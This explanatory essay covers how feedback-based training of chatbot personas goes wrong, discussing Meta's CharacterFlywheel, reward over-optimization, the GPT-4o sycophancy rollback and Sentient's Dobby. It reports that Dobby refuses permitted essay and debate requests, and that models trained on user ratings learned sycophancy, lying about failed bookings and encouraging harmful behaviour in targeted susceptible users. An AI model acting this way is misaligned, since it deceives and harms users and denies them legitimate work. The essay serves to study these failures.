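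To track progress, a language model checked similar conversations held by employees and specialists for refusals to discuss suitable topics, the wrong tone and lapses in personality. The violation rate fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, but the published table stops there, just after the public launch. On a broader set of prompts, charted through version 15, the rate fell less, from about 27% to 16%. The policy clearly improved at following descriptions before launch, but the effect of later training on live conversations is harder to determine.

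The abstract of *CharacterFlywheel* also cites a rise in instruction following from 59.2% to 84.8%. Those figures cover versions 2 to 7 and come from IFEval, a general test that uses verifiable instructions. The ordinary Llama 3 70B scored 87.5% in the same comparison, so the model was mostly regaining ability it already had.

Flint's founders could use the fidelity task almost unchanged. A few members could press Flint to praise a weak essay and record whether it gives in. This would test Flint's bluntness much more directly than asking members which of two replies they enjoy more.

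### Gains and failures after launch

Meta measured two kinds of engagement. Breadth is the average share of days in the test week on which a user was active. Depth is the average amount of activity among users who were active at all, so it can rise if casual users leave. A version should therefore improve both breadth and depth.

The table shows each version's change relative to the current one. The last two columns give the reward model's win rate, which is how often it scored the new version's reply above the old version's.

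| Version | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7% | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1% | +3.8% | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5% | +18.2% | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.1% | −2.9% | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1% | +19.4% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | +8.8% | +11.2% | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4% | +5.0% | 55.7% | 50.3% |

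According to the abstract, seven of the eight versions improved engagement, but only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 clearly improved both measures. Version 8 showed no clear gain on either. Version 9 also let characters make images on request, and a separate test found that this feature raised breadth by 1.7%, which is about all of version 9's gain. Like Chai's retention figures, these results don't show whether users were glad they spent the time.

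Version 12 was the clearest failure. The reward model scored its replies above version 11's in 70.7% of comparisons on user conversations, but depth fell. The researchers concluded that the policy had overfitted to the user conversations behind the reward model. They then set a rule to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%.

The rule doesn't fit their own table very well. Versions 11 and 14 both broke it, and version 14 had the largest gain in breadth. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the last two columns, which was 27 points, compared with 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. The researchers also treat a large gap as a warning, but one bad failure isn't enough to show how wide a gap is dangerous.

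### Why a higher score can mean a worse reply

A reward model is accurate mainly on replies like those it was trained on. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 was right on 72.5% of test pairs from that month's batch, but on only 56% to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. On live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 61% to about 50%, which is chance level. Adding each new batch to the training data restored the accuracy.

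Optimization makes this worse because it searches for high scores, and some replies score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. Suppose each score is the reply's true quality plus a random error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. Then, on average, only half of the apparent improvement in a high-scoring reply is real. Random error like this shrinks the gain but doesn't reverse it. Replies get worse when the reward model has learned a rule that fails outside its data, such as that a blunter Flint is always better.

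Meta's tests before launch show how hard it is to detect over-optimization from win rates alone. For versions 2 to 7, the reward model scored the new version above the previous one in 56.3% of comparisons on average, but human annotators preferred it in only 51.3%. Noisy human votes could explain most of this gap, even though it looks like over-optimization. If people pick the better reply only 65% of the time, a version that is better on 56% of prompts wins 52% of the votes.

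Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided that noise by replacing people with a large "gold" reward model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of replies, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. They could then score every reply with the gold model, whereas collecting human votes on every reply would be too expensive.

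They measured drift as d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one. The gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-N: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how quickly the replies improve at first, and β how strongly over-optimization worsens them. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, using natural logarithms. The curve below uses invented values of 1 for α and 0.25 for β, and assumes that the smaller model's own score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

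| N | Drift (d) | Smaller model's score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 2.41 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at around N = 150, and choosing from 60,000 replies gives about the same quality as choosing from four. A developer who saw only the third column would keep increasing N past the peak. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it then predicted the curve well up to N = 60,000.

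One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With N at 10, the top-scoring answer was "A sponge." At 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which the smaller model scored much higher and the gold model much lower. At 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge, so the gold model has faults too. The more serious problem for a persona is the difference between what raters choose and what they want, which the researchers acknowledge their setup can't capture.

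Larger reward models and more data both delayed the decline. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Using four times as much data helped, but training four times on the same data didn't. Starting from a model already trained to judge replies, as GRAM does, may reduce the number of comparisons needed.

### Newer measurements

DPO also over-optimizes, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. Correcting the training objective for length did not prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

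Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developers allow. When K is small, drift is the limit, and letting the policy change more improves it. Once K passes roughly log M, the votes are the limit, and further drift only exploits the reward model's errors. The allowance for drift should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which is very slowly. Going by the formula alone, raising the study group's 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would increase the achievable gain by only about a quarter.

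Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In the main test, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain and log M explained 99.0%, so the result barely favors the square root. Growth in direct proportion to M explained only 57%. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, which may account for some of the benefit. No people voted in these experiments either, and the researchers selected or reweighted existing replies without training a policy.

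### Which safeguards work

The evidence is strongest for using fresh data. Meta's reward models lost accuracy on later batches and regained it after retraining. In a live test, the researchers trained two copies of the same starting model, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions. The copy trained on the latest prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. The test varied the prompts and not the votes, but it involved real users.

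Gao and colleagues' formula also predicts that repeated rounds help. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, one round of reinforcement learning that moves the policy a distance of 2 gives a gold score of 1.31. Two rounds of distance 1, with a new reward model for the second, give 1.0 each, or 2.0 in total. This assumes that α and β stay the same in both rounds and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption. Flint's developers should also keep the old votes when they add new ones, as Meta did.

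Han and colleagues provide limited evidence for mixing rewards, because they had no version trained on hearts alone and so can't show how much the other two rewards helped. Reducing the heart weight from 0.3 to 0.1 stopped the repeated farewells, but "bye" was still nearly three times as common as in the version without hearts. The lower weight may have worked just because it gave a faulty reward less influence on training. A second reward can prevent a fault only if it gives low scores to the replies where the fault occurs.

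Limits on drift prevent the worst declines, mostly by stopping training sooner. When Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty, the gold score at a given amount of drift didn't improve, although they warn that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-N for a similar effect, so a limit chosen for one method won't suit the other. *PIRA* (2025) notes that such limits often prevent some of the possible improvement. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that weaker optimization doesn't fix a reward model that was wrong to begin with.

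Removing one shortcut at a time is not enough. Meta's researchers deleted every emoji from the replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy was copying the style of earlier messages. The researchers now clean the training prompts too. Averaging several reward models gives only partial protection, according to *PIRA*.

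A stopping rule needs evidence from outside the reward model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends human judgments that developers have kept out of training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests. After each round, Flint's developers could ask all 200 members to compare the new version with the old one, and go back to the old version if members prefer it even though the new one has a higher reward score. With one vote per member, the margin of error is about seven percentage points. A poll that precise is enough to catch a tutor that has started saying goodbye to everyone, but it would probably miss a decline as small as version 12's.

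## GPT-4o in April 2025: what a thumbs-up signal taught

Meta kept its predictions of users' reactions out of reinforcement learning for its characters. But OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when it trained a new version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT's default personality. OpenAI withdrew the new version within days of its release because it was too sycophantic.

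### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, 24 April 2025, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On Sunday night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

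The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward to reinforcement learning, computed from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about tone and style, and the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite its testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

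The live comparison was also a weaker check than it might seem. OpenAI judges such comparisons by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and it had just trained the model to earn thumbs up. A model trained that way should get good ratings whether or not its advice has improved.

### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI states the dates, the extra reward, the test results and its own decision as fact, but it is much more careful about the cause. Its "early assessment" was that each of the changes may have contributed in combination. It believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the thumbs data likely amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted earlier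 the same week, is less guarded and says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

OpenAI doesn't report in either post that it trained the same model without the thumbs reward, which would be the obvious way to measure how much that reward contributed. So the thumbs data is a likely cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown that it was the main one.

Changes that look harmless separately can still do damage together. Suppose Flint, the study group's blunt history tutor, can give a candid reply or a flattering one. The primary reward model scores the candid reply 1.0 and the flattering one 0.4. Two new rewards, based on different kinds of user feedback, each score them 0.2 and 1.0. If the founders add either new reward alone, at a quarter of the total weight, the candid reply still scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.55. If they add both at a quarter each, the primary reward has half the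 weight, and the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let personality problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight when collecting feedback, but did not explain how it would measure that satisfaction.

### How a small preference for agreement grows

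Users usually give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down seconds after reading a reply. By then, a user who asked for help with an essay knows whether she enjoyed the reply, but not what mark the essay will get. If she asked for advice about a quarrel, bad advice also harms the other person, who can't rate the reply.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes earlier research on existing preference data, which found that people are more likely to prefer replies that match the user's views. The paper also proposes a separate bias from the rater's state when voting, which needn't involve agreement.

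*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows when training amplifies a preference for agreement. If raters favor agreement, the reward model gives agreeing replies higher scores on average, and optimization then shifts the policy toward those replies. Under light optimization, the direction of the shift depends only on whether agreeing or non-agreeing replies have the higher average score.

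Suppose that Flint agrees with a student's false thesis in 20% of its replies before training, and that members prefer an agreeing reply to a correction 62% of the time. For simplicity, assume that all agreeing replies have the same score, and so do all corrections. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreeing replies then score 0.5 higher than corrections. The ideal policy multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(0.5/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty.

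| KL penalty (β) | Replies that agree with the false thesis |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 97% |

So a preference can produce a tutor that almost never corrects anyone, even when 38% of the votes went against that preference. Best-of-N has a similar effect. With the same scores and sixteen candidate replies, Flint would agree 97% of the time, because at least one candidate nearly always agrees.

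Checking that corrections score higher on average isn't enough to rule this out. Shapira and colleagues show that a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can reverse the result when optimization is strong. Suppose every correction scores 1, and agreeing replies score 0 except for one extremely flattering reply, which makes up 1% of them and scores 3. With β at 1, training cuts Flint's agreement from 20% to about 10%. With stronger optimization, at a β of 0.25, training raises agreement to 88%, and nearly all of that is the flattering reply.

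Shapira and colleagues found that gaps in favor of agreement were common across the models and datasets they tested, and that the gaps predicted which way behavior drifted. They propose subtracting a penalty from the scores of agreeing replies, just large enough to stop sycophancy from rising. In the example with equal scores, the penalty is 0.5, and Flint would still accept 20% of false theses. The founders would also need some way to tell which theses are false.

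### How people rate flattering advice

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people give flattering replies better ratings. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant read an AI reply that sided with either the poster or the forum.

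In another experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's actions as either justified (the flattering condition) or unjustified (the critical condition). The table compares the two conditions.

| Measure | Imagined dilemma | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |
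| Likelihood of using the model again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |

The difference in quality is only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but optimization can turn small preferences into large changes in behavior. The flattering model's responses were also less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view.

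The experiments probably exaggerate how much candor lowers ratings. In the live chats, the critical model had instructions to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", whatever the user had done. Flint, who is meant to be blunt but fair, shouldn't talk like that. Cheng and colleagues didn't test tactful criticism against flattery, which is the comparison a persona's developers most need.

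GPT-4o was already sycophantic before the April update. In their study, a version dated November 2024 gave the flattering replies to the imagined dilemmas without being told to flatter.

The study later appeared in *Science*, with more than 2,400 participants. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) reports that participants judged the flattering and critical models equally objective. If people can't tell that a model is flattering them, written feedback won't help much, because they will sincerely write that the reply was fair.

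Ratings from a real product show a similar pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analyzed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. They looked for interactions that could lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgments that weren't really their own, or act against their values. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of these received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

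Some users sent a message Claude had written for them, then came back to say they regretted it. Conversations with signs of this kind of harm were an exception, receiving far fewer thumbs up than average. Where users had apparently adopted a false belief, approval stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it.

These data are only correlational. Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down applied to a whole conversation, and Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more candid answer. Severe problems were also rare in a separate sample of ordinary conversations, where the most common one, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand.

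### Simulated users and a susceptible 2%

Some months before OpenAI's update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on thumbs up and down from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). They used KTO in repeated rounds, collecting new conversations in each round.

In one setting, simulated users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs up if it encouraged them. The model at first gave sensible advice but learned to encourage them within a few rounds. In another, the model tried to book a trip and the booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give a thumbs down when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

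A model would be expected to learn to encourage harm if every user rewarded it, so Williams and colleagues changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize those users from the background information in the conversation and encouraged harmful behavior in them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even without being told that these users were gullible, because other differences between the users worked as cues.

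Paid annotators are harder to target in this way, because the policy usually has no information about who will judge its reply. In a community, the rater is often the person in the conversation, and the policy may have months of that person's messages to learn from.

Suppose four of Flint's 200 members reward flattery, and Flint learns to flatter only them. If they receive 2% of its replies, a founder who reads 50 replies at random has a 36% chance of seeing none that went to those four. Even one that does turn up will look like an isolated lapse. The founders would need to check replies member by member, or at least compare Flint's replies to the members who give it the most thumbs up with its replies to everyone else.

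Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, with disappointing results. Mixing in standard safety data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced harmful behavior in the therapy setting, though it improved the model's scores on public tests. Using a second language model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the model being trained stopped lying about bookings and began talking users out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

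The researchers chose how the simulated users would react, so the experiment shows what a model can learn from thumbs ratings under those assumptions. Later evidence from real products supports only part of the result. OpenAI's update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, as the simulation would suggest, but OpenAI didn't say whether susceptible users got worse replies than others. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations were more common among vulnerable users, but didn't trace this to training on those users' ratings.

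### A candid persona with loyal raters

Flint's members may all sincerely say that they want a blunt tutor. Each member then rates Flint's replies to her own essays. She enjoys its bluntness about the Treaty of Versailles and other people's work, but presses thumbs down when it tells her that her argument is circular. If most members do the same, the group will rate candor down in nearly every individual case despite supporting it in principle, and the reward model is trained only on the individual cases.

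Once Flint has softened, the founders may struggle to reverse the change. Students who wanted stern criticism have less reason to stay, and new members join because they like the gentler tutor. When the founders release a blunter version, these raters compare it with the Flint they know, and some will say, correctly, that it no longer sounds like Flint. OpenAI could restore the previous GPT-4o after four days, before many users had grown used to the new one. By August, when it tried to retire GPT-4o, many users were too attached to give it up.

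None of these studies tested a community with a single persona, so this is an inference from how people rate advice about themselves. Devotion could also have the opposite effect if the group admires harshness and applauds when Flint humiliates newcomers. Either way, the founders shouldn't let the fans' ratings decide how candid Flint is.

### When a thumbs-down is right

Thumbs data is too useful to discard altogether. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. If ten members mark down an answer about the Corn Laws, Flint may well have the date wrong, which the founders would want to know.

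*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that positive preferences inevitably carry a bias toward agreement, that more preference data can't remove it, and that constraints on what a model must not do are a sounder basis for training. The first claim seems too strong, because in Shapira and colleagues' analysis the bias depends on the raters. If raters reward corrections, a reward model trained on their ratings would usually reward them too.

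Negative feedback can also mislead. In the booking setting, the simulated users were reacting to a real failure of the booking tool, but their thumbs down penalized the model for reporting it honestly.

A thumbs-down is therefore more useful as a reason to read the reply than as a reward signal. The founders could sort the complaints by hand, correct the factual errors and add the corrections to the training data. They would send complaints about tone to members who didn't write the essay.

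### Later ratings, other raters and direct tests

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence for delayed ratings. The researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant based on Llama 3 8B. For one version, a language model playing the customer rated the conversation as soon as it ended. For the other, the simulated customer learned how the purchase had turned out before rating it. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 real participants, who had to find a product with a required feature and rated the assistant twice on a five-point scale.

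| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no real difference between the assistants, or slightly preferred the worse one. In one example, a separate assistant, built on the older Llama 2 and also trained on immediate ratings, falsely told a customer that two products had 8K resolution.

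The second rating came only moments after the first. It changed because the rater had learned whether the product met the requirement, and a delay without that information might make little difference. The users in Sharma and colleagues' study who had adopted false beliefs might still have pressed thumbs up a month later. Flint's founders could ask students to rate its advice again after a teacher has marked the essay, showing them the mark and the teacher's comments next to Flint's original reply. The founders would have to wait weeks for these ratings and would get fewer of them, because many students won't answer.

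Raters with no stake in the answer can respond much sooner. Cheng and colleagues used 2,000 posts in which the Reddit forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. On average, the 11 language models they tested said the poster was not at fault in 51% of these cases. The forum's verdicts show that a crowd can be candid about a stranger, although the researchers caution that the human answers they used probably reflect American norms.

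The wording of the rating question matters. Participants who read an imagined dilemma had no personal stake in it, but they rated the flattering replies 9% higher after the researchers asked them to put themselves in the poster's place. When a member rates Flint's comments on someone else's essay, the founders should ask her whether the criticism is correct and useful, not how she would feel if she had written the essay.

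Explicit tests for sycophancy would have given OpenAI a score to weigh against its good results. But a generic test can miss what a particular persona has learned. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through public sycophancy and toxicity tests, and the scores often barely changed. When only 2% of users had rewarded harmful advice, the model scored the same as it had before training.

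The founders should therefore build the test from Flint's own conversations. They could take 100 essays with a known flaw and submit each one twice, once as a student who doubts her argument and once as a devoted member who is proud of hers and has praised Flint for weeks. If Flint points out the flaw to the student in 90 cases but to the member in only 60, it is adjusting its verdict to please the member. The founders should decide how large a gap would stop a release before they run the test, so that they don't excuse a large gap because the ratings are good.

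## Dobby: a persona trained to hold one community's creed

Flint's founders worry that it will soften its verdict for a devoted member. Sentient, a company that combines AI with blockchain technology, wanted the opposite from its persona Dobby, released in early 2025. It trained Dobby to stay loyal to personal freedom and cryptocurrency, no matter who asks or how hard they push.

Sentient calls this "loyal AI". The company's white paper, *Training AI to be Loyal* (Oh, Tyagi and Viswanath, 2025), lists three requirements. The community must own the model, so that people use it only with the community's approval and the members share the income. The model's values must match the community's consensus. Members must be able to build in functions that behave predictably, such as a formal check on a mathematical proof.

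### Why a community might want its own model

In an interview with Pandey, *How Sentient’s Reasoning Agent is Outsmarting the Competition*, Sentient co-founder Himanshu Tyagi argues that people should be able to choose among many models with declared values instead of relying on one that averages the internet's opinions. His reasons are that people increasingly get information through AI and that every model has biases from its training data. Oh and colleagues add that a few companies picked the data for today's models, and that their internal teams then shaped the models' values without asking the public.

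This is a fair complaint. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their own preferences had shaped the InstructGPT models. Readers can also discount the opinions of an openly pro-crypto model more easily than those of a model with unstated leanings. Tyagi's argument supports having a choice of models, but it doesn't show that any one of them should refuse to present the other side. Dobby also isn't fully independent of company values, because Sentient built it on Meta's Llama models.

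### What Sentient has documented

Dobby has two small versions with 8 billion parameters each, "Leashed" and "Unhinged", and a 70-billion-parameter "Unhinged" version. The unhinged ones swear a lot. Sentient Foundation's *Dobby-Mini-Leashed-Llama-3.1-8B*, the page for one of the small models, says the company released the small models to collect feedback that would steer the large one. Sentient Foundation's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B* presents the large model as the company's response to that feedback. Neither page explains who gave the feedback, what Sentient asked them or what the company changed as a result.

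Oh and colleagues list five kinds of training data: material on crypto, material on libertarian thought, text derived from Sentient's own paper on model ownership, general instructions, and safety data. They also generated synthetic data (training text written by a model) and looked for a mixture that would make Dobby loyal while keeping it capable and safe. Some of the data came from a "small-scale campaign" among the community, but they don't say how many people contributed or how much of the data came from them.

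The developers promised the details in a forthcoming technical report. Both model pages have a link labeled "Technical Report", but no report with those details seems to be public. The three papers that the Sentient Foundation tags on the large model's page cover model fingerprinting, the ownership scheme and a safety test. When the foundation's organization page listed four models, it listed no public datasets. Sentient doesn't appear to have published a reward model, a preference dataset or an account of the raters. The documented method is fine-tuning on texts that the developers chose and generated.

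The white paper proposes something close to a generative reward model. The community would write a list of its values, and a language model would measure how far Dobby's replies strayed from them. Developers would use those measurements to write harder prompts during Dobby's training, a technique known as adversarial training. Members' judgments would affect the scores only through the list, so the people who wrote it would have more influence than those who rated replies.

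### One vote, and several head counts

Tyagi describes only one community decision to Pandey, in which the community chose the unhinged persona over the leashed one. He doesn't give the turnout or the margin. HackerNoon published the interview through its business blogging program, so the account is promotional.

Both options had the same creed, so the vote could change Dobby's manners but not its beliefs. Similarly, if both replies in every pair of a preference dataset defend Bitcoin, the votes contain no evidence about whether members want Bitcoin defended. Whether a reward model trained on them favors defending Bitcoin will then depend on something other than the votes.

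The company and its partners have nevertheless described the community's role as much larger. TOKEN2049's *Building Open AGI Loyal to Humanity* (2025), a summary of a conference talk by Tyagi, credits over 600,000 participants with selecting Dobby's personality and values. Fireworks AI's *Dobby-Unhinged-Llama-3.3-70B*, a page from a company that hosts the model, puts the number of people who own and control it at about 700,000. Tyagi gives a figure of over 660,000 owners, who each hold a non-fungible token (NFT), a blockchain record linked to the model. In June 2025, CryptoSlate's *Sentient’s AI chatbot Dobby Plus challenges OpenAI with open-source, user-governed AI model* repeated the company's claim that input from over two million users had shaped a newer version.

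None of these figures is a count of raters, because people can own a token or use a chatbot without judging its replies. Tyagi contrasts Dobby's "direct democracy" with an Anthropic experiment that involved about 1,000 people. But one poll settles only one question, however many people take part, so the study group would learn much more about what members want from Flint by collecting 3,000 votes on varied replies than by asking 660,000 people to choose between two tones of voice.

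Sentient may have collected votes on replies too. An unsigned web guide, *exploring sentient ai decentralized approach*, describes a "Dobby Arena" where Dobby NFT holders could chat with the model and vote on its responses. Votes like these could train a reward model. The guide is weak evidence, and neither the white paper nor the model pages mention the Arena.

### What the tests measured

Sentient tested loyalty with Freedom Bench, an internal set of difficult prompts, and reports that Dobby's answers stuck to its intended values much more firmly than the ordinary Llama model's did. Llama is a weak comparison, since nobody trained it to hold those values. The company says it built the test by rejection sampling, which means generating samples until one is accepted, but it doesn't explain what the samples were or who accepted them. If it kept only prompts on which Llama's answers departed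 from those values, Llama was bound to do badly. Sentient also removed parts of the small models' training data and measured the effect on loyalty, but it used the same internal test.

The general benchmarks are easier to interpret. These are the Sentient Foundation's figures for the large model.

| Test | What it covers | Llama 3.3 70B | Dobby 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning across subjects | 54.7% | 55.0% |
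| GPQA | Difficult science questions | 38.4% | 39.4% |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| BBH | A mixture of hard reasoning tasks | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| IFEval | Following instructions that a program can check | 93.4% | 85.4% |

Dobby retains Llama's performance in the first four rows, but in the last row the share of instructions that the model failed to follow more than doubled, from 6.6% to 14.6%. Sentient nonetheless concludes that Dobby retains Llama's performance across these tasks, and Tyagi told Pandey that the company had aligned the model "without performance loss".

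There is little evidence that the creed caused the drop in the IFEval score. A model that learns to resist some requests might become worse at following others, but IFEval mostly checks mechanical requirements unrelated to crypto, such as the length or format of a reply. On the small model's page, the score rose slightly on a stricter version of the measure, from 42.3% to 44.6%. The drop could equally be a side effect of the swearing, or of fine-tuning in general.

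Sentient also ran Sorry-Bench, a public test of how readily models comply with harmful requests. It reports that some guardrails broke, including those on profanity and financial advice, but that the models still resisted dangerous and criminal questions. The profanity is intended, but weaker limits on financial advice are more serious in a model trained to favor one kind of investment. When asked for the best way to gamble money for maximum returns, the leashed small model answered, "Put it in Bitcoin." The large model gave better advice, recommending a mix of stocks, real estate and crypto. Sentient picked these examples for display, so they don't show how often either answer occurs.

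### The student who needed an essay

Sentient illustrates loyalty with a student who says she will fail a class unless she writes an essay criticizing freedom of religion, and asks for a thesis. The large model refuses with an obscenity, calls freedom of religion "non-negotiable" and offers a thesis defending it. In another example, a user asks for an economics professor's opening statement on why crypto is worthless. Dobby writes an opening statement praising Bitcoin, while GPT-4o writes the one requested.

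Sentient presents Dobby's answers as a strength, and perhaps they are for the members who trained it, because nobody can quote Dobby against their cause. But the person talking to Dobby is a student with an assignment due and a thesis that argues the wrong side. Writing an argument for a class doesn't commit anyone to it, and law students and debaters often argue for positions they don't hold. It is also odd for a persona devoted to personal freedom to overrule a user's choice of what to write.

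A defender could reply that human writers turn down work they object to, and that the student can open another chatbot. Sentient also discloses "rigid viewpoints" as a limitation. This defense works for a novelty bot that people seek out for its opinions. It is much weaker for a general assistant, and Sentient deployed Dobby in its search product, Sentient Chat, where users want to know what the other side thinks.

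Dobby could also mistake a real victim for an adversary. Oh and colleagues want it to resist a hostile prompt that tells it to pretend that it lost its life savings to crypto and to explain why Bitcoin is a useless scam. Someone who really had lost their savings might write something very similar, and a model that has learned to treat such messages as attacks could respond by defending Bitcoin. The large model's page has a mild version of this. In response to a comment about coins being great until a wallet is drained overnight, Dobby blames the victim's security and adds, "stop crying about getting rugged", slang for losing money to a fraudulent project.

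Rigid training doesn't distinguish between keeping an opinion and refusing to voice any other. Suppose a debating club assigns one of Flint's members to argue that the Treaty of Versailles alone caused the Second World War. Flint should tell her that it's a bad thesis, then help her make the best case for it. The founders could score separately whether Flint's stated opinion survives pressure, whether it completes the assigned task, and whether it reports facts that count against its own view. Judging by Sentient's description, Freedom Bench covers only the first, so a persona could get a perfect score on it while being no help to anyone who disagrees with it.

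### Raters who profit from the answer

Tyagi told Pandey that Dobby's owners would receive rewards as its usage increased, which would give them a financial interest in the model. Many probably also own cryptocurrency, since they joined through a blockchain project, so they may gain if Dobby persuades other people to buy it. Some may have joined for the money. The unsigned guide advertises Dobby activities under the heading "airdrop opportunities", meaning possible giveaways of tokens.

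Hired raters are paid too, but normally their pay doesn't depend on which investment the model recommends. An owner comparing "Put it in Bitcoin" with advice to diversify has a financial reason to prefer the first, regardless of the user's interests. The usage rewards also bias owners toward answers that keep people chatting, as at Chai. In its launch announcement, the Sentient Foundation (2026) warned against leaving AI to the priorities of shareholders, but owners who earn more when the model is used more have much the same priorities.

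No published data shows how Dobby's owners judge financial advice, so this remains a suspicion. Sentient could easily test it by showing the same pairs of replies to owners and to people who hold no crypto, then comparing their votes. If the groups differed on investment questions but agreed on everything else, the company would have good reason to leave the owners' votes on investment questions out of the training data.

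### Votes weighted by stake

For later models, Oh and colleagues propose to collect members' opinions automatically and weight them by stake, the number of tokens each member has committed to the project. This protects against fake accounts, because opening more accounts doesn't give a person more tokens. It also lets a few large holders outvote everyone else.

Suppose Flint's study group issues 10,000 tokens. Ten members hold 600 each, and the other 190 share the remaining 4,000. The ten prefer reply A, and the 190 prefer reply B.

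| Counting method | Share for A | Share for B | Bradley-Terry gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One member, one vote | 5% | 95% | B ahead by 2.94 |
| One token, one vote | 60% | 40% | A ahead by 0.41 |

The reward model would learn the taste of ten people, and an optimized Flint would follow it.

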